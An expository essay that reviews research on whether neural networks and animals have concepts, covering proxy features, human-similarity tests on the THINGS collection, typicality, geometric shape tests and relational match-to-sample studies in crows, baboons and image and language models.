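A network that groups photographs of cows might be using the category of cows, or it might be using a proxy, a feature such as grass that usually accompanies the category and can stand in for it in a test. Even if sorting new cases is enough for having a concept, sorting cows by the grass around them would show at most that the network has a concept like GRASSY.

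Comparing many categories at once can help reveal a proxy. A network that recognized cows by the grass around them would place cows closer to golf courses than to pigs, but people would not. Researchers have therefore compared networks with people on a wide range of objects, mostly using the odd-one-out test.

### How the odd-one-out test works

In this test, a person sees three pictures and picks the one least like the other two. Given a cat, a dog and a candelabra, almost everyone picks the candelabra. The choice is harder with a knife, a table and a candelabra, because several pairings are reasonable.

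The pictures usually come from THINGS, a collection covering 1,854 kinds of object with common English names. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, compared many image networks with 1.46 million answers that Martin Hebart and colleagues had collected from 5,301 people. Hebart's team had also put 1,000 of the questions to 25 people each to see how often they agreed. Because people often disagreed, the most any system could match was about 67% of individual answers, by always giving the most popular one. Guessing would match 33%, so a score of 50% is about halfway between chance and the maximum.

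An image network only produces embeddings, so the experimenter calculates how similar each pair is, finds the most similar pair and counts the remaining picture as the odd one out. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

s(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

Here x · y means multiplying the matching numbers in the two embeddings and adding the results, and |x| is the length of x. The similarity is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

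Suppose a network's embeddings have only three numbers:

- poodle: (2, 2, 1)
- mastiff: (2, 1, 2)
- sheep: (2, −2, 1)

Each vector has a length of 3, so we divide each dot product by 9. The similarity of the poodle and the mastiff is (4 + 2 + 2)/9, or 0.89. The similarity of the mastiff and the sheep is (4 − 2 + 2)/9, or 0.44, and that of the poodle and the sheep is (4 − 4 + 1)/9, or 0.11. The two dogs are the closest pair, so the sheep is the odd one out.

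Now suppose the experimenter ignores the second number. The poodle and the sheep both become (2, 1), so their similarity is 1 and the odd one out changes from the sheep to the mastiff. The network and the photographs are the same as before, and the network did not pick anything either time.

Real experimenters choose less arbitrarily, but their choices still affect the scores. For networks trained on ImageNet's labels, Muttenthaler and colleagues calculated similarities from two layers and reported the better result. They also used some of the human answers to learn a new weighting of each network's embeddings. This made the networks agree substantially more with people, even about objects that weren't used to learn the weighting. The embeddings therefore contained more of the information behind people's judgments than the unweighted similarities showed.

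### Image networks and eight broad classes

Muttenthaler and colleagues found almost no relationship between a network's accuracy on ImageNet and how well its similarities agreed with people's, with a correlation of 0.099. The size and design of a network also made little difference. Training mattered more, and networks trained on captioned pictures, or on larger and more varied collections than ImageNet, agreed with people better. Accurate networks did do well on triplets built from ready-made classes, where the right answer was the picture from a different class. The ability to tell categories apart therefore seems to be different from the ability to relate them to one another as people do.

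Agreement also depended on the subject. The networks captured similarities involving animals and food well, but not those involving sport or royalty. This makes sense if the networks rely on appearance, because a crown and a throne are similar mainly in how people use them.

In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) trained networks on ImageNet's photographs but replaced its thousand labels with as few as eight. To create the labels, they found the three directions in which CLIP's embeddings of the photographs varied most and divided the collection in half along each one. A simple network trained on the resulting eight classes matched human similarity judgments on THINGS better than any other model they tested, including CLIP itself and DINOv3. Training on the coarse labels with about 1% of the photographs still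 did better than training on all of them with the thousand labels.

Mehta and Bonner also made a set of eight classes by hand, without CLIP, from three distinctions: natural or artificial, large or small, and indoor or outdoor. Training on these classes also beat training on the thousand labels. But networks trained on classes based on raw pixels matched activity in the higher visual areas of the brain less well than an untrained network did. So the classes have to be based on broad distinctions that mean something to people.

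This result makes it harder to infer particular concepts from similarity scores. A network can score very well by separating animals, food and vehicles as cleanly as people do, even if its training rarely required it to tell a dog from a cat. The eight-class network did better than the thousand-label network on 82% of objects, but each object's score compared that object with all the others, so the broad divisions could also explain this. A human-like score on THINGS is therefore better evidence that a network has the concept ANIMAL than that it has the concept DOG.

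### Language models that answer for themselves

Language models can do quite well on THINGS without any pictures. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave LLaMA3-70B a few descriptions paired with the words they described, then a new description without its word, such as "Earth's natural satellite" for "moon". They used the activation from which the model was about to produce the word as the object's embedding. Choices computed from these embeddings matched 52.4% of people's answers, compared with 43.5% for FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed embedding. The model did worst on questions where people had apparently relied on colour or texture, which is understandable because the people were looking at pictures.

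A language model can also answer the question itself. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave 77 models a text version of the test in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*. Each question named one of 128 objects from THINGS and asked which of two others was more similar to it. They built a map from each model's 35,000 answers, placing objects close together if the model had judged them similar. They then rotated, shifted and resized the map to fit a similar map based on people's answers, and measured how much of the variation in the human map it explained.

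Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions was the best predictor of a close fit to the human map. Larger models also tended to fit better, but size did not help predict the fit once the analysis included other differences between the models. Training on images did not help either. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fitted the human map less well than some open models with much lower scores on standard reasoning tests. FastText did notably well despite being far smaller than any of the language models. Much of the similarity between everyday objects seems to be recoverable from the words that appear near their names in text, without any reasoning about the objects.

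A model's own answers can be very different from the choices an experimenter computes from its embeddings. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2025) compared the two using 2,539 questions about which of two words is closer in meaning to a third. The table shows how often some of the instruction-tuned models agreed with the majority of people. The average person agreed with the majority 82% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

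| Model | Choice computed from embeddings | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 80% | 44% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 80% | 48% |
| Gemma2-2B | 79% | 70% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79% | 79% |
| Gemma2-9B | 82% | 83% |

The smallest models have embeddings about as human-like as those of the largest, but their answers are no better than chance. Nearly all their answers were in the right format, so a misunderstanding about format can't explain much of the gap. Researchers who looked only at the embeddings would have credited these models with judgments they can't make. The same doubt applies to image networks, which have no answers of their own to compare with the computed ones.

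The title of *Cat, Rat, Meow* comes from a test item on which people and models differed. Most people said that "meow" is closer to "cat" than "rat" is, but "rat" was closer in the embeddings of every model that had only been pretrained. Grouping "cat" with "rat" fits the category of animals better. People were presumably thinking about what goes with cats, and nobody would conclude from their answer that they lack the concept ANIMAL. A mismatch with human answers on a similarity test is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a concept.

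### Typical and untypical members

A robin seems a better example of a bird than a penguin does. Psychologists call this typicality, and Eleanor Rosch made it central to the study of categories in the 1970s. A model that sorts by a proxy for a category could include roughly the right members but rank them wrongly by typicality. If it grouped birds by how often their names occur near "nest", for example, it might include most birds but treat chickens as better examples than eagles.

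Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, tested boundaries and typicality separately in more than 40 language models, using 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic experiments by Rosch and others. To test boundaries, they had a clustering algorithm divide the items into as many groups as people had used. They then compared the two divisions using adjusted mutual information, which measures how well an item's group in one division predicts its group in the other, corrected for chance, so that 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means a perfect match. Every model scored above chance, and the best layers typically scored about 0.55. BERT-large, an older model about a hundredth the size of some of the others, scored 0.60.

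To test typicality, they calculated the similarity between each item and the name of its category, such as "robin" and "bird". They then checked whether the items closest to "bird" were the ones that people rated as the best examples, using Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings. It is 1 if the order is the same, 0 if there is no relationship and −1 if the order is reversed. Without ties, the formula is

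ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. Suppose people rank four birds in the order robin, eagle, chicken, penguin, and a model's similarities give chicken, eagle, robin, penguin. The differences are 2, 0, 2 and 0, so Σd² is 8 and ρ is 1 − 48/60, or 0.2. Most of the models scored below this. BERT did better, at 0.38, as did some older methods that give each word a fixed embedding.

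Shani and colleagues conclude that language models capture the boundaries of our categories but miss much of their internal structure. They could not test leading closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, because the method requires access to embeddings. The method also assumes that a model would represent an item's typicality as closeness to the category's name, which is doubtful. People write about chickens mostly in connection with food and farming, and this affects how close "chicken" is to "bird" regardless of whether the model represents chickens as typical birds.

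Language models contain a good deal of graded information. Xu and colleagues used LLaMA3-70B's embeddings to predict how people rate the members of a category on features such as the speed of animals. Across 52 category-feature pairs, the median correlation with human ratings was 0.82. Typicality might depend on a mixture of such features that similarity to a single word doesn't capture.

Shani and colleagues argue that the gap arises because language models compress information more aggressively than people do. They score a way of grouping items by adding the information it preserves about individual items to the average squared distance between the items and the centre of their group. Lower is better, and groups computed from the models' embeddings scored lower than human categories. But they computed those groups with k-means, a clustering algorithm that works by making those distances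 small. Groups that people made for other reasons were always likely to score worse, so this comparison is weak evidence about whether people and models organise concepts on different principles.

A language model could have a concept despite the typicality gap, just as someone who grew up at an Antarctic research station might consider penguins the most typical birds and still have the concept BIRD. Such a person would have an unusual conception of birds, in Millikan's sense, and the same could be true of the model. The gap does suggest that the model forms its groups differently from how we form ours, which is a reason to look for proxies.

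The boundary score of 0.55 concerns which things belong to the category at all, but it is less serious than it may seem because the clustering algorithm had no information about which division people had in mind. A carrot can be grouped with potatoes as a vegetable or with traffic cones as something orange. When Xu and colleagues assigned objects to the nearest human category instead of using an algorithm to find the categories, 90.6% of the assignments were correct.

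### Does the structure hold across tasks?

If one representation of LIZARD guides everything a person does with lizards, different tasks should reveal roughly the same similarities between lizards and other things. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, using data from three tasks involving 15 reptiles and amphibians and 15 tools. Students in Belgium had listed each item's features in Dutch. Americans had either judged which of two items was more like a third or rated the similarity of pairs from 1 to 7.

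The human results agreed closely despite differences in language and task. Similarities based on the lists of features explained 96% of the variation in those based on choosing between two items, and 84% in those based on ratings. Between choices and ratings, the figure was 72%.

Suresh and colleagues then gave the same tasks to GPT-3, and the choice and rating tasks to models from the FLAN family. GPT-3's features and choices were each fairly close to the human results, but its ratings explained less than half of the variation in either. FLAN-XXL's ratings did not even reliably separate the reptiles from the tools. The researchers suggest that these models may lack a stable core of concepts behind their answers to different tasks. Alternatively, GPT-3 may have had such a core but been bad at using a seven-point scale. *Cat, Rat, Meow* shows with small models that a model's answers can be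 much worse than the information in its embeddings would allow.

Newer models look more stable in one respect. Xu and colleagues varied the examples that came before each description and checked whether the similarities between LLaMA3-70B's embeddings changed. The similarities after one example had a correlation of 0.80 with those after 120 examples, and after 24 examples the correlation was 0.97. The similarity structure therefore stays much the same whichever examples the model gets. But this result concerns the model's activations within a single task, whereas Suresh and colleagues found that models' answers were unstable across different tasks. Researchers would need to give current models all three tasks to find out whether that instability remains.

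A model can also be stable for the wrong reason, because it ignores context that should matter. Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026), in *LECAT*, tested this with 199 generalisations such as "airplanes are fast". Being red should make no difference to whether an airplane is fast, having strong engines should make speed more likely, and having broken engines should make it less likely. They measured how strongly a model expected "fast" as the next word by comparing its probability with that of the model's most likely word:

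G = log p("fast") − log p(most likely word)

G is 0 if "fast" is the most likely word and negative otherwise.

Mun and colleagues tested open models with between 14 million and 32 billion weights. Larger models were better at ignoring irrelevant details but worse at using helpful ones. The smallest model ignored irrelevant details successfully for 71% of generalisations, and some of the larger ones did so for over 95%. Helpful details, like strong engines, raised the expectation above that for the plain generalisation 82% of the time for the smallest model and about half the time for the largest models. The researchers suspect that larger models have memorised the plain generalisations.

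In part, this may reflect what people write. "Airplanes are fast" is a more natural sentence than "airplanes with strong engines are fast", and a model could assign it a higher probability without representing well-engined airplanes as slower. But Mun and colleagues also trained a small model on stories about invented groups, such as the "pezzdens", who are fast. Repeating the bare statement made what the model learned less flexible, while mixing examples, exceptions and explanations made it more flexible. A bare statement can therefore itself act as a proxy, because a model that has memorised "pezzdens are fast" can answer the obvious question about pezzdens while having learned very little about them.

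### Quadrilaterals, baboons and people

Researchers can control simple shapes much more precisely than photographs, so mistakes about shapes can be better evidence of which features matter. In 2021, Mathias Sablé-Meyer and colleagues gave people and baboons an odd-one-out test with six four-sided figures. Five had the same shape but differed in size and orientation. The sixth was a copy with its lower right corner moved, so that a rectangle, for example, no longer had four right angles. The test used eleven shapes, from squares to quadrilaterals with no parallel sides, right angles or equal sides.

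According to *Relational Constraints on Neural Networks Reproduce Human Biases Towards Abstract Geometric Regularity* (Campbell, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), people made more errors as the shapes became less regular, across ages, cultures and levels of education. The baboons did well above chance, but they found squares no easier than irregular shapes.

Sablé-Meyer's team also tested two computer models. CORnet, an image network designed to resemble the part of the brain's visual system that recognises objects, made errors like the baboons', and further training on the quadrilaterals did not change this. The other model, a program that described each figure by properties such as right angles and parallel sides, made errors like people's. The team concluded that people represent shapes with symbols that baboons and neural networks lack.

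Campbell and colleagues showed in 2023 that a neural network could produce the human pattern without built-in symbols. They restricted part of the network so that it could use only the similarities between the six figures, not the features of any one figure. One of their training methods also rewarded the network for capturing differences in geometric properties, which ordinary pretraining does not do.

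Some ordinary pretrained networks also show the pattern. In *Human-Like Geometric Abstraction in Large Pre-trained Neural Networks*, Campbell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) ran about 60,000 of the original trials on three of them, treating the figure whose embedding was farthest from the rest as the network's choice of odd one out. ResNet-50, an older network trained on ImageNet's labels, made errors like the baboons'. DINOv2 and CLIP made more errors on less regular shapes, and their errors matched people's most closely, though CLIP's also correlated somewhat with the baboons'. DINOv2 was trained on images without captions, so a network does not need language to show the human pattern.

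DINOv2 was trained on 142 million images and ResNet-50 on 1.2 million, but their training tasks and designs also differed, so we can't tell which difference mattered. The later networks had a smaller advantage on another test, extending 37 geometric concepts from a few examples to new figures. CLIP scored 70%, DINOv2 66% and ResNet-50 64%.

It is too early to credit DINOv2 with the concepts RIGHT ANGLE or PARALLEL. Photographs are full of doors, books and screens, so a network could represent rectangles well just because they are common, without representing what makes them regular. A better test would use shapes that are regular but rarely photographed, such as a kite with two right angles. If these were as easy for DINOv2 as they are for people, familiarity would be a much less likely explanation.

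### Boge's concept proxies

Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, argues that networks have something close to concepts, which he calls functional concept proxies. These are parts of a network that give it abilities like those that concepts give people, or even better ones, but that sometimes fail in ways that show they are not concepts. Boge's proxies are inside the network, unlike grass, which is a proxy in the photograph. A part of a network that responded to grass would be a rather poor concept proxy for COW.

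Boge does not want to exclude networks by definition, so he adopts a modest account of concepts, drawing on Camp and on Newen and Bartels. On this account, concepts are fairly stable representations that a thinker can revise and combine, and that explain what the thinker can do. He still hesitates to attribute concepts to networks, partly because of the kinds of mistakes they make. He also sees little evidence that current systems are conscious, and he thinks conscious experience sometimes contributes to what concepts let us do. For example, someone might picture a triangle and draw a conclusion from the image without being able to put the reasoning into words.

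The point about consciousness is hard to apply to sorting tests because consciousness makes no obvious difference to the results. The point about mistakes is more useful, but applying it requires a way to tell which mistakes matter. People who took a missing pulse as proof of death were sometimes wrong, but they still had the concept of death. Mistakes seem to matter when they follow the supposed proxy. For example, if a network calls almost anything on grass a cow and misses cows on beaches, its mistakes show that it was using the grass.

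Machine-learning researchers call such cases the Clever Hans problem, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended movements by the people questioning it. Boge adds the Actually Smart Hans problem, in which a network might succeed by using features that generalise very well but that no human has a concept for. He discusses AlphaFold2, which predicted protein structures to within experimental accuracy in about two-thirds of the test cases at a 2020 competition. Its predictions did not directly show biologists how a protein's sequence determines its structure.

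This possibility complicates the search for proxies, because disagreement with human labels may not be a failure. Suppose a network splits photographs of dogs into two groups that look the same to us. It might be responding to the make of the camera or to an early sign of disease. Human labels could not distinguish these explanations, but new photographs from other cameras or the dogs' later medical records could help.

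### How to rule a proxy out

The simplest control is to remove the suspected proxy or pair it with the wrong category, as ImageNet-9 does by pasting dogs onto backgrounds from other pictures. This works only for proxies that someone has thought of. Texture is another obvious candidate, since networks trained on ImageNet rely on texture more than people do and on shape less. Muttenthaler and colleagues mention a related 2022 experiment by Jagadeesh and Gardner, in which networks could find the odd one out when it belonged to a different category but could not distinguish natural images from scrambled ones. A network that can't distinguish a picture of a dog from a scrambled version of it is probably not using the arrangement of the dog's parts.

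Researchers can also choose the wrong answers so that a proxy would not help. In a 2022 memory test, Sablé-Meyer and colleagues showed people a geometric figure and then asked them to find it among six. They chose the other five to have similar average brightness and similar representations in CORnet. People made errors on as few as 1.8% of trials, so they must have been using something these measures don't capture. Campbell and colleagues trained a standard network on the task with random wrong answers, and it became almost perfect. But the network did much worse than people when given the same trials they had seen.

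The proxies worth testing depend on the learner. Qiu and Leong (2026), in *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, taught invented categories such as "modi" to 24 children aged five to seven and to a small image network. Each category was defined by shape, size or surface pattern, and the children and the network both saw six pairs of examples. When the examples were easy to compare and only one pair had labels, the children scored 100% on shape categories and 69% on size categories, while the network scored 53% on shape and 91% on size. The scores are not strictly comparable, because the children's counted only the members they found and ignored non-members they wrongly accepted. Still, the pattern suggests that if every modi in training were both star-shaped and large, a child would probably learn to pick out stars and the network large things. They would then classify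 a small star differently, even though they had agreed on every training picture.

No set of controls can exclude every proxy, and an image network can use only appearances. People also recognise most dogs by their appearance, but they treat it as evidence that can mislead. Some owners have had their chow chows clipped and dyed to look like pandas. An image-only network would probably place a photograph of one near the pandas, and so would many people until they learned about the dye. Experimenters could tell a model that accepts both images and text about the dye, then check whether it expects the animal to bark, eat meat and have puppies.

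## Matching by sameness and difference

A network can recognise dogs by the texture of their fur and cows by the grass around them, but no feature of this kind is common to all pairs of identical things, which can include sounds, smells and ideas. A pair of identical cherries doesn't share a colour, shape or texture with a pair of identical spanners. The two pairs share a relation between their members, so a subject that groups them together seems to need something like the concept SAME. Psychologists have spent decades looking for SAME and DIFFERENT in animals and young children, and machine-learning researchers have borrowed their tests.

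### Pairs, and pairs of pairs

In a simple same-different task, the subject gives one response to identical items and another to items that differ. A pigeon might have to peck the left key when it sees two red triangles and the right key when it sees a red triangle and a blue star. The experimenter then checks whether it can do the same with new shapes. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, list parrots, dolphins, baboons and pigeons among the animals that have learned to do this with two items.

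An even simpler task is to match one item to another, such as choosing a square over a triangle after seeing a square. Bees can learn this. Hochmann, Tuerk and colleagues (2017), in *Children's representation of abstract relations in relational/array match-to-sample tasks*, explain that the task doesn't require a concept of sameness, because the animal can hold the square in memory and choose whatever matches it. The animal has to compare the items, but it doesn't have to represent sameness. A word processor's search function finds a typed word in much the same way.

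The psychologist David Premack designed a harder test, relational match-to-sample, which he described in 1983. Suppose the sample card shows two circles, one choice card shows two triangles, and the other shows a square and a cross. The right choice is the two triangles, because they are the same as each other, like the circles. If the sample had been a circle and a star, the right choice would have been the square and the cross. None of the shapes on the sample appears on the choice cards, so remembering them doesn't help. Premack reasoned that the subject must represent the relation on each card and then compare the relations.

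Matching by sameness and difference is surprisingly difficult. Hochmann and colleagues found that children did not succeed reliably until age six, and many animals fail even after tens of thousands of trials. Premack succeeded with Sarah, a chimpanzee who had learned to use tokens for "same" and "different". Other chimpanzees failed, which suggested that symbols might be necessary.

### The crows and the amazons

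Two hooded crows later passed a relational matching test without learning any symbols. Smirnova, Zorina and colleagues (2015), in *Crows Spontaneously Exhibit Analogical Reasoning*, first trained them to match cards by colour, by shape and by number of items, then showed them cards with pairs of items. On each trial, a crow chose between two cards by removing one from the cup it covered. On the relational trials both cups contained mealworms, so the crow could not learn the right answers from the reward.

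In the first sessions on size, shape and colour, the crows together were right on 56 of 72 relational trials, or 78%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They did about as well on trials where the right card also matched the sample physically, at 73%, and they did not improve over later sessions. Obozova, Smirnova and colleagues reported in *Analogical reasoning in amazons* that amazon parrots could also match by relation without earlier training on the task.

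*Population differences in performance on Relational Match to Sample* (Kroupin and Carey, 2021) points out that for every relational trial, the crows got three rewarded trials on which the correct card matched the sample in both its items and its relation. The crows could have learned from these to pay attention to the relation, but they would have had to learn very quickly, since both did well from the first session.

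Nelson argues that the birds could succeed only by being aware of an abstract relation, and that this requires concepts. His argument starts from Sellars's idea that animals steer by inner maps, in which each mark represents a thing by the mark's own appearance and position. A bold mark could represent a large thing and an italic mark a small one. An animal with such a map could match single items by size without representing sameness. If the sample were a large oval, the animal would look for another bold mark.

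Sameness is harder to represent on the map. If we placed two marks close together when the things they stand for are the same, and far apart when they are different, the distance between marks could no longer represent the distance between things, which an animal needs to find its way around. Nelson conjectures that any other physical arrangement of the marks would cause a similar problem.

Nelson thinks the reason is that sameness concerns other representations and not things directly. If someone hands you a pack of cards and asks whether they are different, you need to know in what respect. They are all cards, but they belong to different suits. Similarly, a bird that matches pairs by shape has to ignore whether their colours differ. So he takes SAME and DIFFERENT to work on representations of shape, colour and size, which a map cannot do.

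The weakest step is the conjecture about maps. A road map can show population by the size of its circles and still show distances. An inner map could similarly have an extra mark beside each pair of things, larger for pairs that are more alike. A bird could then match pairs by choosing the card whose mark was closest in size to the sample's. The mark does represent a relation, as Nelson could reply, but only as an amount, and measuring how alike two things are probably doesn't require a concept.

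### Matching amounts of similarity

Penn and colleagues had already proposed this kind of explanation for other animals. They argued that an animal can measure how much the items on each card vary, and then choose the card whose items vary about as much as the sample's. The table illustrates this with invented similarity scores between 0 and 1. In every trial, the subject chooses between a pair of identical cups, which scores 1.0, and a pair made up of a key and a leaf, which scores 0.2. It chooses the pair whose score is closer to the sample's.

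| Sample | Sample's score | Gap from the cups | Gap from the key and leaf | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical spoons | 1.0 | 0 | 0.8 | Cups |
| A shoe and a lemon | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | Key and leaf |
| Two spoons, one slightly longer | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 | Cups |

The spoons and the shoe with the lemon are ordinary trials, and the subject can get both right just by comparing amounts, as someone might match glasses of water by how full they are. The unequal spoons are a better test, because a subject that noticed the difference in length and used SAME and DIFFERENT would choose the key and the leaf, which also differ, while one that only matches scores would choose the cups.

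Some animals do seem to respond to amounts in this way. To measure the variety in an array of items, researchers use entropy, a quantity from information theory:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is each kind of item's share of the array. If all 16 icons in an array are identical, there is one kind with a share of 1, and H is 0. If all 16 are different, each has a share of 1/16 and contributes 4/16, so H is 4. For two different icons, H is only 1. An animal that used SAME and DIFFERENT should find two different icons as clear a case of difference as 16, but an animal that relied on entropy should find them much harder to tell from identical ones.

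In 2001, Joël Fagot and colleagues trained two baboons and two people to match arrays of 16 icons. When the sample shrank to two icons, the people did almost as well as before. The baboons did as well as before when the two icons were the same but fell to chance when they were different, as one would expect if they were relying on entropy. Hochmann and colleagues also mention that pigeons and baboons have trouble distinguishing 16 identical icons from 13 identical icons and three odd ones. The mixed array has an entropy of about 1, as does a pair of different icons.

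About 80% of human adults who learn to sort such arrays classify any array with some variety in it as "different." But people don't always think of sameness when it would help. In one experiment by Leyre Castro and Edward Wasserman, 52% of adults failed to learn within 48 trials to sort pairs into same and different. Nobody would conclude that these adults lacked the concept SAME, so an animal's failure is also weak evidence that it lacks the concept.

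On the relational trials, the crows saw only pairs, so they succeeded with a difference in entropy that was too small for the baboons. Either the crows are better than baboons at judging variety or they were using something else, and we can't tell which from their scores. Smirnova and colleagues warn against assuming that crows process the cards the way people do.

A single overall score would sometimes give the wrong answer. In one of Nelson's examples, the sample is a red circle and a yellow circle, and the pairs have to match by colour. The right card shows a green square and a blue cross, and the wrong one shows a green square and a green cross. Suppose a pair gets half a point each for sharing a colour and sharing a shape. The sample scores 0.5, the right card 0 and the wrong card 0.5, so a bird matching these scores would choose the wrong card. To choose correctly, it would have to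 score colour separately. This complicates the explanation but doesn't refute it, since Penn and colleagues cite evidence that apes can judge variety in colour while ignoring size and shape.

Penn and colleagues conclude that relational match-to-sample could not, even in principle, show that an animal has an abstract concept of sameness. They want evidence that the animal can use sameness in a variety of further inferences, whatever things are being compared. The test results are still some evidence, since an animal that passes with new shapes has at least shown that it isn't relying on particular shapes. But Penn and colleagues are right that a high score leaves two very different explanations open, and looking inside the subject would help to decide between them.

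### Inside two image networks

Researchers used to doubt that ordinary neural networks could learn sameness at all. Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, argue that earlier networks failed because they had a separate input number for every object. Training never adjusts the weights for objects missing from the training data, so such a network can't extend what it has learned to them. Networks that represented each object by a pattern across many numbers did much better. One that was trained to tell pairs of identical objects from pairs of different ones could then compare pairs of pairs without further training, even when every item was new.

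In 2023, Alexa Tartaglini and colleagues found that CLIP's image network could learn to judge sameness and apply it to unfamiliar kinds of pictures. Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, then examined how such networks do this. They fine-tuned several pretrained image networks on two tasks, using simple objects in 16 shapes and 16 colours. One task was to judge whether two objects matched in both shape and colour. The other was a version of relational match-to-sample, in which each picture contained two pairs of objects and the network had to judge whether both pairs showed the same relation. CLIP's image network and DINOv2, which was trained only on images, scored at least 97% on new pictures in both tasks.

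These networks divide a picture into small patches and compute an activation for each one. Components called attention heads move information between the patches. In the first half of CLIP's network, most heads moved information within a single object. In the later layers, they mostly moved it beyond the object. Lepori and colleagues call these the perceptual stage and the relational stage. On the task with two pairs, attention between the members of a pair peaked before attention between the pairs, the same order in which a person might solve the problem.

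They also intervened on the activations to find out what information the network was using. They could change the network's answer to "same" for two objects that differed only in colour by replacing one object's colour information with colour information from another picture. This didn't disturb the object's shape information, and they could likewise replace shape without disturbing colour. So the network represented the two properties separately and used both.

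The more important result for SAME comes from the task with two pairs, where the researchers found one direction in the activations for "same" and another for "different", whatever the objects looked like. Adding the "different" direction to an identical pair at the fifth layer reliably made the network treat the pair as different. Adding the "same" direction to an identical pair did not flip the network's answers. The intervention also worked on DINOv2, but not on the other pretrained networks they tried.

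This is better evidence than a high score because it shows that the network has a state that represents the relation within a pair and that later processing uses. The birds' choices did not show this. The network also had to treat a red circle and a blue circle as having the same relation as two objects that differed in everything, so it could not pass just by checking whether two pairs were about equally varied. It might still compute a similarity score and classify anything below a cut-off as "different", but that would produce the sharp distinction that most people made and the baboons did not.

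The network's ability to judge sameness had limits. Lepori and colleagues replaced the colour or shape information for both objects with identical invented activations. A network that could compare anything would judge the two objects to be the same. This network usually did so when each invented activation was the sum of two real representations, but less often when it was a blend of them. It failed completely when the activations were random numbers. The researchers conclude that the comparison is "somewhat abstract", since it doesn't depend on memorised objects but doesn't work on everything.

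The network's failure on random numbers shouldn't count for much against its having the concept SAME, because people have that concept even though they can't compare two patterns of activity that the eyes could never send to the brain. A more serious limit is that an image network can't apply SAME to tunes, prices and excuses, as people do, so what it has may be closer to LOOKS THE SAME.

### When objects compete with relations

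Many current models can attempt relational matching without special training. In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) tested models that accept both images and text. Each trial introduced a nonsense word with two example pictures, such as three blue circles in the order small, large, small, and three red triangles in the same pattern. The model had to say which of two new pictures the word also applied to. One showed the pattern with new objects, such as green squares, while the other reused a blue circle and red triangles but broke the pattern.

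Neither answer is wrong, since the word could refer to the objects or to the pattern. The researchers therefore measured how often each model chose the pattern. They ran every trial twice, swapping the order of the pictures the second time, so that a habit of answering "A" would cancel out. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini chose the pattern 32% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 43% of the time, while GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it every time. When told to think step by step, GPT-5.4-mini chose it 83% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 almost 100%.

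Larger models generally preferred the pattern more strongly. In the Gemma-4 family, the preference rose from 26% in the smallest model to 100% in the largest. The trend was less regular in the InternVL3 family, where the two smallest models had no preference, a larger one preferred the objects, and only the largest always chose the pattern.

The models could have used an obvious proxy in these pictures. The picture with the pattern had objects of only one shape, like the examples, whereas the other mixed shapes. Removing this difference changed the preferences of the six retested models by at most two percentage points. Using a harder relation had more effect. When the examples shared only the number of objects they contained, GPT-5.4 chose the picture with the right number 82.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 93% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 99%.

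A single score for variety can't explain all of this, because small-large-small and small-small-large contain the same mixture of sizes. A model could instead score each pair of objects, with 1 for a match in size and 0 for a mismatch, and choose the picture whose list of scores matches that of the examples. If the pairs are ordered first-second, second-third and first-third, small-large-small gives 0, 0, 1 and small-small-large gives 1, 0, 0. But this is a much weaker rival explanation, because such a list describes the pattern itself, whatever the objects are.

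The models also did worse when colour and size varied slightly, even though every object was still recognisably red or blue, small or large. With the strongest variations, one of the larger Gemma-4 models fell from about 100% to 92%, and a smaller one fell from about 75% to 50%. If a model first classified each object as red or blue and then compared the labels, slight differences in shade should hardly matter. The smaller model's drop is therefore some evidence that it compares raw appearances, though it may also have become less reliable at classifying the objects.

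Minegishi and colleagues found two competing tendencies inside the models. In the early layers of the larger Qwen3.5 models, the activations for the example pictures were more similar to those for the picture that reused their objects. In later layers, they were more similar to those for the picture with the same pattern. The smallest Qwen3.5 model did not switch in this way and showed no preference between the pictures. The researchers describe these tendencies as an object circuit and a relational circuit, though they have not fully worked out either one.

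They then tested whether the relational part affected the model's choices. In one Gemma-4 model, they disabled the three attention heads that most strongly supported choosing the pattern. The model's preference for the pattern fell from 100% to 50%, the level of guessing. Disabling these heads also hurt performance on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles about inferring rules from coloured grids, more than disabling three others at random. So the model uses them for more than one kind of task. However, when the model could reason in writing, it chose the pattern 100% of the time even without them. It must have another way to reach the same answer, which these experiments don't explain.

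### Should crows and networks get the same verdict?

Nelson's argument is about the task, so it should apply to anything that passes. If relational match-to-sample requires awareness of an abstract relation, then the fine-tuned CLIP and DINOv2 networks seem to have SAME and DIFFERENT, and the larger models that Minegishi and colleagues tested probably do too. Anyone who doubts this should conclude that passing the test is weaker evidence than Nelson claims, for crows and amazons as well as for networks.

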